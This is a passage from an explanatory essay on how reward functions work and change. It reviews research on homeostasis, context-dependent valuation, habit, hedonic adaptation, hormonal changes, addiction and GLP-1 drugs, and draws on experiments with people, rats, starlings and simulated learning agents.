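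Homeostasis does not always prevent overeating, as obesity shows. This is probably at least partly because evolution tuned the feedback for food that was plainer and scarcer than it is today. If so, homeostasis offers protection only in environments like the ones in which it evolved, which had no stock markets or video games.

A reward that shrinks with each success also isn't enough to prevent extremes. Suppose a person has 100 waking hours a week and divides them between work and friends. If w is the number of hours at work, the total reward is

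9 ln(w) + ln(100 − w)

Each hour at work is worth less than the one before, but the best choice is still to work 90 hours, because the first term has nine times the weight of the second. A person stops sooner only if something else is rewarding enough to compete or if more work becomes unpleasant. Homeostasis guarantees that more will become unpleasant only when the set point is within reach. Someone who wants more money than they could ever earn will act just like someone who wants as much as possible. Juechems and Summerfield use the same formula to describe addiction, since some exponents make one goal dominate all the others.

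Status also depends on rank, so if everyone in an office wants to be the most admired person there, most of them will never reach their target. The desire for money can remain unsatisfied even in someone whose needs are modest. Dinner satisfies a person's hunger for the evening, but someone who only wants to be certain of never going hungry still has a reason to keep saving, because each extra pound makes hunger slightly less likely.

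An experimenter could test whether a reward saturates by giving someone increasing amounts of it for free and measuring how hard they would work for more. Asking people if they are satisfied is not enough. If the reward saturates, their effort should fall towards zero. Their effort for other rewards should not fall, or they may just be tired. The effort should also recover after a period without the reward, which distinguishes satiety from permanent boredom. If there is a true set point, people should work to avoid going past it.

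Food passes these tests reasonably well. Company passes some of them in mice. An hour of contact satisfied the need, isolation brought it back, and isolated mice showed no extra interest in objects. The reunion experiments did not test whether a mouse would work to escape from too much company. The evidence for humans is thinner, because Tomova measured ratings and responses to pictures but not effort, and lists this as a limitation. An individual puzzle fails the recovery test, since a solved crossword doesn't become interesting again after a week without it, though the appetite for crosswords in general might return.

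Lotteries come close to giving people wealth for free. In 2017, David Cesarini and colleagues reported that Swedish lottery winners reduced their yearly earnings by only about 1% of the prize, so someone who won a million kronor earned roughly 10,000 less a year. If people worked mainly to reach a set point for wealth, large prizes should have had a much bigger effect. But people also work for companionship, status and something to do. A cleaner test would offer winners money for a task so dull and solitary that nobody would do it for any other reason.

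## Why the alternatives change what an outcome is worth

The worth of an outcome varies with the other outcomes available or recently encountered, which is called *context dependence*. *Intrinsic rewards explain context-sensitive valuation in reinforcement learning* (Molinaro and Collins, 2023) gives the example of an ice cream cart that usually sells only vanilla and chocolate. A customer who prefers chocolate happily orders a scoop, then notices that the cart now has pistachio, which they like even more. The same chocolate is now slightly disappointing.

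The chocolate would also be worth less if the customer had just eaten a large lunch, but that is homeostasis, because the customer's body has changed. If the customer loved chocolate at six but finds it sickly at forty, when equally hungry and offered the same flavours, the rule that turns chocolate into reward has changed. An experiment on context has to change the alternatives while keeping the person's body and tastes the same. Most of these experiments therefore last a few hours at most and use points or small sums of money, which don't fill anyone up.

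### Range normalisation and the mistake it predicts

The best-known formula for context dependence is *range normalisation*, which scores an outcome by where it falls between the worst and the best outcome in its context:

worth = (outcome − lowest) / (highest − lowest)

Suppose a café sells two cakes that a customer would rate 1 and 5 out of 10, and a better café sells a 7 and a 10. The 5 gets a score of 1 because it is the best cake in its café, and the 7 gets a score of 0 because it is the worst in its café. These scores work for choosing within either café, because the better cake always has the higher score. But if a friend offers the customer the 5 and the 7, and the customer chooses by the stored scores, they will take the 5.

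People can make this mistake even if they only partly normalise. Let w be the weight the customer gives to the relative score, and 1 − w the weight they give to the plain rating divided by 10. The 5 is then worth w + 0.5(1 − w) and the 7 is worth 0.7(1 − w), so the customer picks the wrong cake whenever w is more than one sixth.

### Choosing ten cents over a euro

In *Reference-point centering and range-adaptation enhance human reinforcement learning*, Bavard, Lebreton and colleagues (2018) looked for this mistake in 60 people. The participants learned by trial and error about four pairs of abstract symbols. The symbols in the first pair paid €1 or nothing, and those in the second paid 10 cents or nothing. With the third pair, people lost €1 or nothing, and with the fourth they lost 10 cents or nothing. One symbol in each pair gave the better result 75% of the time, and the other 25% of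 the time. The researchers then had people choose between the two symbols in every possible combination, without telling them the results.

The better of the 10-cent symbols paid 7.5 cents on average, and the worse of the €1 symbols paid 25 cents. Yet people picked the 10-cent symbol in 71% of the choices that included it and the €1 symbol in only 41%. They also preferred the 10-cent symbol when choosing directly between the two. People were also more likely to pick a symbol that occasionally lost them 10 cents than one that occasionally won them 10 cents. The formula predicts this too, because getting nothing scores 1 when the alternative is a loss and 0 when it is a win.

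Bavard and colleagues ran a larger version with 800 people in 2021, which Molinaro and Collins later reanalysed. Some pairs of symbols paid 10 points or nothing, and others paid 1 point or nothing. The crucial choice was between a symbol with a 25% chance of 10 points, worth 2.5 on average, and one with a 75% chance of 1 point, worth 0.75. Range normalisation gives both winning amounts a score of 1, so it values the first symbol at 0.25 and the second at 0.75. People chose the first symbol, the better one, 42% of the time, which is less often than chance. Relative scoring also showed an advantage in the same data, because people learned almost as well when a tenth as much was at stake. They picked the better symbol in 67% of low-stakes trials and 71% of high-stakes ones.

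People make this mistake in many countries. Anlló, Bavard and colleagues (2023), in *Outcome context-dependence is not WEIRD*, repeated the experiment with 561 people in 11 countries, including Iran, Japan, Morocco and the United States. Participants chose correctly only 33% of the time in the crucial pair, and did worse than chance in every country. When the same people then saw the same options with the amounts and odds written out, they chose correctly about 60% of the time, so a dislike of risk can't explain the mistake. Rats also encode rewards relatively, according to *Humans and Rats*, a 2026 summary by the Bordeaux neuroscience institute INCIA of experiments that gave the two species parallel tasks.

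### Dividing by the total

For years the main rival formula was *divisive normalisation*, which economists and neuroscientists borrowed from research on perception:

worth = outcome / (sum of all outcomes in the context)

In many experiments the two formulas predict much the same choices. Bavard and Palminteri (2023), in *The functional form of value normalization in human reinforcement learning*, separated them by varying the number of options, since adding a mediocre option increases the sum but leaves the range alone. Here is what happens to an option worth 50 points in three of their contexts:

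| Outcomes in the context | Range score of the 50 | Divisive score of the 50 |
|---|---|---|
| 14, 50 | 1 | 0.78 |
| 14, 32, 50 | 1 | 0.52 |
| 14, 50, 86 | 0.5 | 0.33 |

If people divided each outcome by the total, they should have liked the 50 from the second context less than the 50 from the first. Bavard and Palminteri found no such drop across eight experiments with 500 people in all. If anything, people preferred the 50 from the second context, which had three options.

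Range normalisation didn't fit perfectly either. People chose the best option from a wide range (86) more often than the best from a narrow one (50), though both should score 1. They also valued middle options hardly more than the worst ones. Bavard and Palminteri fixed this second problem by raising each score to a power, averaging about 3, so that a middle option scored 0.5³, or about 0.13, instead of 0.5. But the fix failed when they sometimes blocked the best option, leaving people to choose between the other two. The middle option then became much more attractive, although its payoffs and the range hadn't changed. This suggests that what people do with an option affects how much they value it, which neither formula allows for.

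### The satisfaction of picking the best

Molinaro and Collins propose that people get a bonus for achieving their goal, which in these experiments is to pick the best option available:

reward = ω × (goal bonus) + (1 − ω) × (outcome)

The bonus, weighted by ω (omega), is 1 if the person picked the best option and 0 otherwise. The ice cream customer enjoys the chocolate as much as ever but misses the bonus because it wasn't the best flavour. In the data from 800 people, ω averaged 0.56. It was higher when people could see what the other symbol would have paid (0.60) than when they couldn't (0.53), which makes sense if they need that information to know whether they picked the best one.

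The goal model did better on data from the 2021 experiment, but range normalisation did slightly better on data from the 2018 one, so Molinaro and Collins designed a new experiment with 50 people and two sets of three symbols. Each set had a symbol worth about 14 points, one worth 50 and one worth 86. The researchers sometimes showed all three symbols in a set together and sometimes showed only two. The 50-point symbol often appeared with the 14-point one in the first set, so it was often the best choice, but in the second set it often appeared with the 86-point one, so it was often the wrong choice. Both sets had the same range, so range normalisation gives both 50-point symbols a score of 0.5.

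When people later chose between the two middle symbols, 76% of their choices went to the one that had often been the best option. They also rated it at 56 points and the other at 39, although both had given 50. The result replicated in a second sample of 55 people.

Range normalisation can still explain people's choices if each pair is treated as a separate context, because a 50 then scores 1 next to a 14 and 0 next to an 86. Molinaro and Collins tried to rule this out by keeping the unavailable symbol and its payoff on the screen, and got the same result. But people could have ignored a symbol they weren't able to choose. *A reinforcement learning and sequential sampling model constrained by gaze data* (2026) averages two range scores, one based on every outcome in the experiment and one based only on the current trial. With equal weights, this formula would give the favoured middle symbol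 0.75 when it appears with the 14, and the other middle symbol 0.25 when it appears with the 86. So the experiment refutes range normalisation only if the range covers the whole set of outcomes.

### Habit

Wagner, Wolf and Kiebel (2025), in *Action repetition biases choice in context-dependent decision-making*, offer a more deflationary explanation. In their model, people learn the true average payoff of each option, without any normalisation, but also get into the habit of choosing certain options. Each option has a habit strength b between 0 and 1, which changes whenever its context comes up:

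b ← b + η(1 − b) if the person chooses it

b ← b − ηb if the person passes it over

Here η (eta) is the speed at which habits form. If η is 0.1, ten choices in a row take the habit strength b from 0 to about 0.65. People then choose according to the learned value plus the habit strength. They prefer the better 10-cent symbol to the worse €1 symbol because they have spent the whole experiment choosing the first and avoiding the second.

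In one experiment, 49 people saw two symbols that each gave a reward 70% of the time. One was paired with a symbol that gave a reward 50% of the time, and the other with a symbol that gave one 40% of the time. If people judge a symbol against the average of its pair, they should prefer the one from the 70–40 pair, because it is 15 points above its pair's average and the other is only 10 points above. But the researchers showed the 70–50 pair 50 times and the 70–40 pair only 30 times, so people had more practice choosing the 70% symbol from the 70–50 pair. When people first chose between the two 70% symbols, 71% picked the one from the 70–50 pair. In similar experiments that showed both pairs equally often, most people had preferred the symbol with the worse partner.

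The habit model fitted best in 12 of 15 datasets, including the ones from 2018 and two of Bavard and Palminteri's. It explains why blocking the best option made the middle one more attractive. It also predicts Molinaro and Collins's main result, because people in that experiment had chosen one middle symbol many times and the other hardly ever, but Wagner and colleagues didn't reanalyse that experiment.

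The habit explanation is a serious challenge to the others, but two findings are hard to explain by habit alone. First, people gave higher ratings to the symbols they had chosen more often, whereas a habit of action should not change their opinion of the payoffs. Second, context can affect how people value options before they have made any choices. Tohidi-Moghaddam and Tsetsos (2025), in *The timescale and direction of influence of a third inferior alternative*, showed 98 people three coloured coins one at a time, three times each, and asked how much each coin was worth. In one version, the best coins were worth 55 and 50, and the third was worth either 18 or 40. People gave the two best coins lower values when the third was worth 40. They had collected every coin equally often, so they had no reason to form a stronger habit for one of them.

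Neither formula fully fits the results of the same experiment. Raising the third coin from 18 to 40 should widen the gap between the two good coins from 0.14 to 0.33 under range normalisation, and narrow it from 0.041 to 0.034 under divisive normalisation. On average the gap narrowed slightly, but for many people it widened. Tohidi-Moghaddam and Tsetsos suggest that people build up a coin's value by comparing it with the others one at a time, and that these comparisons are somewhat random. They also found that it made no difference whether the third coin was on offer when people chose between the good ones, so the effect came entirely from the alternatives people had met earlier.

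More than one of these processes is probably at work. Habit is now the leading explanation for the classic mistakes, which come from experiments where people choose the same symbols repeatedly. It explains the pistachio example less well, because the pistachio can spoil the chocolate on a customer's first visit, before a habit has formed.

### Starlings that remember being hungry

An animal's past hunger can also act as a context. In 2004 the behavioural ecologist Alex Kacelnik and colleagues taught starlings about two food sources that gave identical rewards, one when the birds were hungry and the other after they had been fed. Given a choice later, the birds preferred the source they had met when hungry, whether or not they were hungry when they chose. In 2005 Lorena Pompilio and Kacelnik found that starlings could prefer that source even when its food took longer to arrive. In 2006, with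 Spencer Behmer, they found the same kind of preference in locusts that had learned to associate two smells with equal amounts of food. Juechems and Summerfield also mention evidence that full animals prefer the foods they got when deprived.

This seemingly irrational preference follows from homeostatic reward if the animal has a simple memory. In the earlier example, where food and water both have a set point of 10, a meal of 3 units is worth 2.72 to an animal at (4, 8) and 1.61 to one at (7, 8). If the animal stores these numbers as the values of two food sources, but doesn't store how hungry it was, it will prefer the first source from then on. It is mistaken to use the old rewards to predict the next ones, because its reward function, which hasn't changed, gives both foods the same reward in any one bodily state.

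Hunger may also change how food tastes, since a locust's taste receptors respond more strongly to nutrients it lacks. If so, the locust would have perceived the food it encountered when hungry as richer than the other food, and remembered it that way.

### Decoys and reference points

A *decoy* is an option that hardly anyone picks but that changes how people choose between the others. In a 1982 experiment, Joel Huber, John Payne and Christopher Puto found that a product became more popular when they added an option that was clearly worse than that product but not clearly worse than its competitor. Range normalisation never changes the order of two options within the same context, so it can't explain how a decoy could reverse people's preference between them. A theory of decoys has to compare options feature by feature instead.

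The effect is also often hard to reproduce. In 2014 Sybil Yang and Michael Lynn reported that only 11 of their 91 attempts to produce it had worked. Shane Frederick and colleagues found in the same year that it tended to disappear when people saw or tasted the products instead of reading numbers about them. Results on how a poor third option affects choices between two good ones are similarly mixed. Tohidi-Moghaddam and Tsetsos recount that researchers have reported effects in both directions, and that some of these failed to replicate or changed direction on reanalysis.

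Findings about reference points have held up better. A *reference point* is the level that separates what a person sees as gains from what they see as losses, so a £500 bonus is bad news to someone who expected £1,000. Kahneman and Tversky made the idea central to their theory of choice in 1979. In 2020, a large team repeated their questions with about 4,000 people in 19 countries, and 94% of the results held up, though often in weaker form. But the effect of the alternatives people saw while learning an option's value may fade with repeated choices. In *Implicit Counterfactual Effect in Partial Feedback Reinforcement Learning*, about 65% of people's first choices between two equally good symbols favoured the one that had been paired with a worse alternative, but the preference was no longer statistically significant over four choices.

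### Whether context changes reward or only the record of it

All this could be true even if the reward function didn't depend on context. The chocolate might bring the same reward whatever the alternatives, and the brain might then record that reward on a scale that adjusts to them. The range formula is the same whether it describes the reward a person receives or the brain's record of it.

One argument for the second view is that brains also rescale many things unrelated to reward. *Adaptive coding occurs in object categorization* found that people classified the same blends of a face and a house better when the other blends covered a narrower range. *Partial adaptation to the value range* (Padoa-Schioppa, 2019) describes how neurons in the orbitofrontal cortex, a region above the eyes, respond less steeply to value when monkeys choose between juices with a wider range of values. These findings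 make an encoding explanation plausible, but they don't show that encoding causes people's mistakes, because choices would stay the same if the rest of the brain corrected for the new scale.

People's reports of the payoffs are better evidence. Bavard and Palminteri asked participants how many points each symbol paid on average, and the answers depended heavily on where the symbol had ranked in its context. Those answers also reproduced people's choices almost perfectly. Someone who enjoyed winning but knew the amounts would have reported them correctly, so these people seem to have stored the wrong numbers. People who can't remember a number might instead report how much they like the symbol. But Molinaro and Collins describe an experiment in which people who regularly had to estimate payoffs later showed weaker context effects than people who had to rate their feelings. The question an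 experimenter asks is much more likely to affect memory than to affect an innate reward function.

Pompilio and Kacelnik reported in 2010 that starlings remembered how long different options took to deliver food, but still chose according to how good each option had been relative to the alternatives in its original context. If the birds remembered the delays correctly, distorted memory of the delays can't explain their choices. They might still have stored a separate, distorted memory of how good each option was.

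Dubey, Griffiths and Dayan (2022), in *The pursuit of happiness*, put the comparison into the reward itself. Their simulated agents receive

w₁ × (objective reward) + w₂ × (reward minus expectation) + w₃ × (comparison with a desired level)

and in many environments they learn faster than agents that receive only the objective reward. This gives a reason why evolution might have favoured such a function. It isn't evidence that humans have one.

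Complete range normalisation also implies that the customer has no reason to prefer the café whose best cake is worth 10 to the one whose best cake is worth 5, because both cakes score 1. Yet almost everyone would prefer the first café. One could treat both cafés as a single context once the customer is deciding between them, but the theory would then need a rule for which alternatives count, and nobody has one that works outside the laboratory.

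Overall, the human evidence seems to favour distorted learning and memory over a distorted reward function. But nearly all of it concerns points and money, which people have to learn to value, so it hardly tests a reward function in Butlin's sense. The studies of animals working for food are more relevant.

### What a modeller would have to add

If context distorts only the record, a modeller can give chocolate ice cream a fixed reward for a given bodily state, and describe the distortion separately. Recovering the reward from the record means running the formula backwards:

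outcome = lowest + score × (highest − lowest)

A score of 1 could stand for a value of 5 or 10, depending on the range the person had in mind, so the modeller has to know that range. It may be easier to describe the options in full, or let the person try them side by side, and then see which they choose.

If habit causes the distortion, the modeller needs a history of the person's choices but doesn't need to change the reward function. Inferring value from behaviour can be misleading in this case. Someone who has bought vanilla every Friday for years because the shop was always out of chocolate may keep buying it even when chocolate is available, and an observer would conclude that they like vanilla more than they do.

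If context changes reward itself, the reward function has to include the alternatives as inputs. With ten flavours, 512 possible menus include chocolate, and without a formula, chocolate could need a separate reward value for each menu. Range normalisation would reduce the extra inputs to two, the worst and best flavours on the menu.

Molinaro and Collins's goal bonus is harder to include in a model, because the modeller has to know what the person was trying to do. *Reward function compression facilitates goal-dependent reinforcement learning* treats outcomes that meet a current goal as a third class of reward, alongside primary rewards and the things people learn to associate with them. Someone whose goal is to try every flavour on the menu, rather than to get the best one, would count a scoop of vanilla as a success, while someone who came for pistachio would not.

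## How rewards change over a lifetime

A person's reward function is *non-stationary* if the same situation gives them a different amount of reward at different times. Suppose a woman who chased the ice cream van as a girl ignores it at forty. Her reward function has changed only if she gets less reward from the same ice cream when she is just as hungry and has the same alternatives. There are other possible explanations. She may have just eaten lunch, or the van may have switched to a cheaper recipe. Both are changes in the situation, if we count her stomach as part of it. Or the van may have been sold out every time she reached it this summer, so the learned value of its chime has fallen and hearing it no longer cheers her up. In that case a cone would taste as good as ever, and a few successful trips would restore the chime's value.

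To test whether a person's reward function has changed, researchers could return the person to the old situation, give them the thing they used to find rewarding without making them seek it out, and measure the reward before they have had time to learn anything new. If the old reward comes back, the function never changed.

Sweetness does seem to become less rewarding as people grow up. Children prefer sweeter drinks than adults do, and when Desor and Gary Beauchamp retested a group of teenagers about ten years later, in 1987, the group preferred less sugar than before. Susan Coldwell and colleagues reported in 2009 that adolescents with a weaker taste for sugar also had lower levels of a chemical that growing bones release. Sugar may be more rewarding to children because they need the energy to grow.

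That explanation also shows a weakness in the test. One could count growth as part of the body's state, like hunger, and say the rule never changed, though this may not always work. A convenient way to sort cases is to treat whatever varies within a day or a week as part of the situation, and slower changes in the body as changes in the function.

### Getting used to things

The best-known claim about changing rewards is that people get used to almost everything, which Philip Brickman and Donald Campbell named the *hedonic treadmill* in 1971. In 1978, Brickman and colleagues asked 22 lottery winners to rate their happiness out of 5. The winners averaged 4.0, against 3.8 for people who had won nothing. But 29 people paralysed in accidents averaged 3.0, which doesn't suggest that they had got used to their paralysis. The researchers also had no ratings from before the wins and accidents.

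Later studies followed the same people for years. The largest ones use a German survey in which thousands of people rate their life satisfaction every year on a scale from 0 to 10. How much people adapt depends heavily on what happened to them.

On average, people seem to adapt fully to marriage. Richard Lucas and colleagues reported in 2003 that life satisfaction rose slightly around the wedding and returned to its earlier level within about two years, though some people stayed well above where they had started and others ended up below.

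People adapt only partly to a rise in income. Rafael Di Tella and colleagues followed 7,812 Germans from 1984 to 2000 and found that about 65% of the effect of a rise in income disappeared over the next four years. The effect of a lottery win may last longer. In a 2020 study of Swedish winners by Erik Lindqvist, Robert Östling and David Cesarini, people who had won large prizes were still more satisfied with their lives over a decade later, although the effect on how happy they felt was much smaller.

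Lucas and colleagues found in 2004 that people who lost their jobs did not, on average, fully regain their earlier life satisfaction, even after they found new jobs. Lucas also followed 679 Germans for about seven years before and seven years after they became disabled, and found a large drop in satisfaction with little sign of recovery. But Andrew Oswald and Nattavudh Powdthavee, using British data, estimated that people who became disabled recovered between a third and a half of the satisfaction they had lost.

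None of this is good evidence that reward functions change. Unemployed people may stay dissatisfied because unemployment keeps giving them bad days, and newlyweds may become less satisfied because the parties and presents stop. People may also use the scale differently over time, so that an 8 after five years of marriage describes a better life than an 8 before it. And rating one's life is a judgement, which can differ a lot from how one feels day to day. In 2005 Jason Riis and colleagues gave handheld computers to 49 dialysis patients and 49 healthy people and asked about their moods at random moments for a week. The patients' moods were about as good as the healthy people's.

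### Expectation as part of the reward

Fading satisfaction could also come from a reward function that never changes but takes expectations as an input. Dubey and colleagues built the function mentioned in the previous section to study this. In symbols it is

f = w₁r + w₂(r − Q) + w₃(r − ρ)

Here r is the objective reward, Q is the value the agent has learned to expect from its action, and ρ (rho) is the desired level, or *aspiration level*, which the researchers chose for the agent.

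In one study, researchers put simulated agents in a small grid with walls, poison and one square of food, and searched for the weights that led an agent to collect the most food. In one version, the food stayed in one place for the agent's whole life of 2,500 steps. In another, the agent lived for 5,000 steps and the food moved to a different corner every 1,250 steps.

| What the agent's reward depends on | Total when the food stays | Total when the food moves |
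|---|---|---|
| Food only | 1,322 | 840 |
| Expectation only | 1,447 | 1,483 |
| Comparison only | 2,097 | 2,669 |
| Expectation and comparison | 2,067 | 2,846 |

Comparing rewards with an aspiration level helps because it makes the agent explore. With an aspiration level of 0.95, an empty square gives a reward of −0.95, so the agent lowers its estimate of that square's value and tries somewhere new. An agent rewarded only for food gets 0 from every empty square and has no reason to prefer the ones it hasn't visited.

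The moving food shows why it might be useful to take good things for granted. An agent rewarded only for food gets 1 at every step and, with γ at 0.99, comes to value the food square at 1/(1 − 0.99), or 100. An agent that compares gets only 0.05 per step and values the square at 5. Adding expectation brings the value to about 1.04. When the food disappears, the three agents' prediction errors on the next step are about −1, −1 and −2, respectively. An error of −1 barely changes an estimate of 100, so the food-only agent keeps waiting on the empty square, while the other two soon leave.

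The same function does badly in some settings. An agent whose aspirations are too high becomes pessimistic about every square, and one whose aspirations are too low is content to stay where there is no food. In a larger grid, where reaching the food sent the agent back to a distant starting area, the comparison-only agent lowered its estimates of the starting squares' value so often that it began to avoid the food. Adding expectation prevented this. When ten options were nearly the same, comparison brought no extra reward and left the agent dissatisfied. When the options kept changing, an agent with a fixed aspiration level did worse than one with no aspiration level (30,880 against 32,220). An agent whose aspiration level constantly rose did best (34,609) but became less and less satisfied.

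The agents with aspirations may have done better partly because the food-only agents explored at random. In the simplest task with ten options, a standard algorithm that favors uncertain options when exploring beat every agent with aspirations.

The function is also hard to fit to the survey data. Suppose, more simply than in the simulations, that expectation eventually catches up with r and the aspiration level stays fixed. An improvement in r then has an immediate effect of w₁ + w₂ + w₃ and a lasting effect of w₁ + w₃. For 65% of the effect of income to fade, w₂ has to be 65% of the total weight. It would have to be 100% for the effect of marriage to fade completely, and close to zero for the effect of disability to last as it does in the German data. No single set of weights fits all three, unless the events themselves keep getting better or worse.

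If people do have such a reward function, it remains stationary throughout the hedonic treadmill. The change is in Q, a learned value that rises to match the reward.

### Puberty, parenthood and age

Puberty provides much better evidence that the reward function itself can change. Adult male hamsters that have never mated come to prefer a place where they have smelled a female, but juvenile males don't. Margaret Bell and Cheryl Sisk showed in 2013 that giving juveniles testosterone is enough to create the preference, and that blocking dopamine receptors prevents it. The juveniles had no sexual experience to learn from, so the scent seems to have become a primary reward. Castrated adult males also failed to form the preference unless they were given testosterone, so the reward depends on having the hormone at the time and not just on having grown up.

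Nobody can run this experiment on children. But sexual interest appears around puberty in every known society, and humans probably haven't replaced such an old mechanism with learning alone.

The evidence on friends is weaker. In 2005 Margo Gardner and Laurence Steinberg had 306 people play a driving game, either alone or with two friends watching. Teenagers took many more risks when friends were watching, but adults over 24 did not. A brain-scanning study of only 40 people, by Jason Chein and colleagues, found that being watched increased activity in the ventral striatum, a region that responds to reward, in teenagers but not in adults. Daniel Abrams and colleagues reported in 2022 that reward regions responded more to the mother's voice than to strangers' voices in children under 13, but more to strangers' voices in older teenagers. All three studies compared different people at different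 ages, and their results would be much the same if teenagers had simply learned that friends now matter more to their lives than parents do.

Parenthood changes what rats will work for. Virgin females usually avoid newborn pups, whereas mothers will press a lever to get them. In a 2001 experiment by Brandi Mattson, Joan Morrell and colleagues, rats eight days after giving birth tended to prefer a chamber where they had met pups to one where they had received cocaine. By day sixteen, more of them preferred the cocaine chamber. The hormones of pregnancy and birth explain much of mothers' attraction to pups, but not all of it, because virgin rats also start caring for pups after living with them for about a week. In humans, Lee Gettler and colleagues found that testosterone fell sharply in Filipino men who became fathers, but researchers have yet to show that this changes how rewarding the men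 find a baby.

Apparent changes in what people find rewarding in later life often turn out to be changes in their situation. Older people tend to prefer spending time with close friends and family to meeting new people, which looks as if novelty has become less rewarding. In 1999, Helene Fung, Laura Carstensen and Amy Lutz asked older Americans to imagine that a medical advance had given them twenty more years of healthy life, and the preference disappeared. Younger people in Hong Kong showed the same preference for familiar company when they imagined they were about to emigrate. Since imagining these situations can't have changed anyone's reward function, the preference seems to depend on how much time people think is left.

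What people say they value changes slowly. When Taciano Milfont and colleagues surveyed about 4,000 New Zealand adults repeatedly over three years, those who cared more than others about values such as tradition or achievement mostly still did at the end. That could be true even if everyone's values shifted in the same direction with age. The survey is also weak evidence about reward in Butlin's sense, because "tradition" is a learned idea, and a teenager could give the same answers about it before and after developing an interest in sex.

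### Two theories of addiction

Addiction is the most studied case of a drastic change in what someone pursues, and the two leading theories disagree about what has changed.

Terry Robinson and Kent Berridge proposed in 1993 that addictive drugs increase *wanting* without increasing *liking*. Part of their evidence comes from rats' facial expressions. Rats lick their lips at sugar and gape at bitter tastes, much as babies do. Rats with almost no dopamine make no effort to eat and will starve beside food, but they still lick their lips when sugar touches their tongues. In 2000 Cindy Wyvell and Berridge instead raised dopamine by injecting amphetamine into the nucleus accumbens, part of the striatum. When a cue for sugar appeared, the rats pressed a lever for sugar much more than usual, but they didn't lick their lips more when they tasted it.

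In this theory, repeated drug use makes the dopamine system permanently more reactive, or *sensitised*, so that cues for the drug produce intense wanting even in someone who no longer enjoys it. Jun Zhang, Berridge and colleagues wrote this down in 2009. In its simplest form,

pull of a cue = κr + γV(s′)

where r is the stored reward, V(s′) is the learned value of what comes next, and κ (kappa) is the present reactivity of the system. Suppose that a cue predicts a drug worth 5 and nothing afterwards. Its pull is 5 when κ is 1 and 15 when κ is 3, and the person has learned nothing in between.

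An experiment with salt suggests that the brain can do something like this. Mike Robinson and Berridge taught rats in 2013 that a lever signalled a squirt of water as salty as the Dead Sea, and the rats learned to keep away from it. The researchers then used drugs to make the rats' bodies short of salt for the first time in their lives. The rats ran to the lever and nibbled it before they had tasted salt in their new condition. If the brain only stored old rewards and updated them by experience, the rats would have had to taste the salt again first. (Multiplying by κ can't turn a negative number into a positive one, so Zhang and colleagues also offered a version that adds a term instead.)

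So the three-way test misses one kind of change. In a sensitised person, the drug may bring the same pleasure as before and its learned value may be accurate, but the brain converts that value into action at a higher rate. Rigoli, who ties the reward function to craving, would call this a changed reward function, but someone who ties it to pleasure would not.

George Koob and Michel Le Moal argue that repeated drug use lowers a person's baseline mood. Each dose sets off a counter-reaction in the brain that is slower and longer-lasting than the drug's effect. If the next dose comes before the reaction has worn off, the reactions build up. Suppose a person's mood is normally 0 and the first dose lifts it to 10. After months of heavy use, it might be −8 without the drug and 0 with it. The drug now lifts mood less than it used to, but it has become the fastest way to feel normal, and ordinary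 pleasures aren't strong enough to bring the person's mood back to 0.

Serge Ahmed, Koob and colleagues tested this in 2002 using the kind of brain stimulation that Olds and Milner had discovered. They let some rats take cocaine for one hour a day and others for six. The six-hour rats took more and more cocaine, and over the same period they needed a stronger current before they would work for the stimulation, as if everything had become less rewarding. The one-hour rats showed neither change.

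Brain scans of people give some support to both theories. Isabelle Boileau and colleagues gave healthy men three doses of amphetamine and found that a further dose released more dopamine than the first had, even a year later, as sensitisation predicts. But Nora Volkow and colleagues found in 1997 that people who had been addicted to cocaine released less dopamine than others when given a stimulant, and got less of a high from it, which fits a lowered baseline better. The baseline theory is less able to explain why people relapse years after withdrawal has ended, often after seeing an old friend or an old street corner. Both changes could occur in the same person, with a lowered baseline driving use from day to day and sensitised responses to cues causing relapse later.

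Neither theory should be taken to mean that a drug permanently changes everyone who becomes addicted to it. Lee Robins followed American soldiers who had been addicted to heroin in Vietnam and found that only about 12% became addicted again within three years of coming home. Leaving the place where they had used heroin seems to have been enough to keep most of them from becoming addicted again.

### Medicines that change what people want

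Prescription drugs can have similar effects. Some drugs for Parkinson's disease stimulate dopamine receptors directly. Daniel Weintraub and colleagues surveyed 3,090 patients in 2010 and found compulsive gambling, shopping, eating or sexual behaviour in 17% of those taking such drugs and 7% of the rest. The study wasn't a randomised trial, but in many patients these compulsions fade when doctors reduce the dose.

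GLP-1 drugs, which imitate a hormone that the gut releases after a meal, seem to work in the opposite direction. Martin, Carmichael and colleagues (2025), in *Tirzepatide on ingestive behavior in adults with overweight or obesity*, gave 114 adults tirzepatide (which also imitates a second gut hormone), an older GLP-1 drug or a placebo, and let them eat as much lunch as they liked. The tirzepatide group ate about 900 kilocalories at lunch at the start, and after three weeks ate about 525 fewer than the placebo group. They reported weaker cravings for sweet, fatty and starchy foods, but not for fruit and vegetables. They did not report trying significantly harder to restrain themselves, so they apparently found the food less tempting.

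It is less clear whether their reward function had changed. A drug that imitates a fullness hormone may simply signal to the brain that the person has recently eaten. Consistent with this, Martin and colleagues found that the drug reduced appetite before meals but not afterwards, when everyone was full. The exception for fruit and vegetables is weak evidence of a more selective effect, because few people crave these foods enough for a drug to reduce the craving. The brain scans were inconclusive. The main measure, which combined responses to pictures of several kinds of rich food, did not change significantly, although responses to sugary, fatty foods fell in some regions.

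The effect on the brain may also wear off. *Central nervous system effects of GLP-1 receptor agonists* (Brucar, Miller and Volkow, 2026) reviewed 37 human imaging studies, many of them very small. Reward regions often responded less to food after a single dose, while longer treatment tended to have weaker or more mixed effects. Penn Medicine's *Tirzepatide may only temporarily suppress brain activity involved in ‘food noise’* (2025) describes one patient with electrodes in the nucleus accumbens. Tirzepatide reduced the signals that accompany a preoccupation with food, but both the signals and the preoccupation returned between the fifth and seventh months. Findings on behaviour are also mixed. According to *Changes in Eating Behavior and Food Preferences After Semaglutide or Tirzepatide Initiation*, people on semaglutide still had better control of their cravings after two years in one trial,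 but in another study its effect on appetite was clear at 20 weeks and no longer significant at 40.

Alcohol is a more interesting test, because feeling full explains less of a drop in drinking than of a drop in eating. Klausen, Justesen and colleagues (2026), in *Once-weekly semaglutide versus placebo in patients with alcohol use disorder*, gave 108 people with obesity and alcohol use disorder either semaglutide or a placebo for 26 weeks, along with therapy. The share of days spent drinking heavily fell by 41.1 percentage points with semaglutide and 26.4 with the placebo. Craving also fell more with semaglutide, and a chemical trace of alcohol in the blood fell only in that group, so self-reporting can't explain the whole difference. But 57% of the people on semaglutide had nausea at some point, against 7% on placebo, and many must have guessed which treatment they were getting.

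People who lost more weight on the drug tended to cut down more on heavy drinking. Alcohol is high in calories, and Klausen and colleagues didn't measure what people ate, so they couldn't tell whether the drug made alcohol less rewarding or made calories in general less attractive. The drug had no clear effect on smoking among the 31 smokers in the trial, but that group was too small for the result to count against a general dulling of reward.

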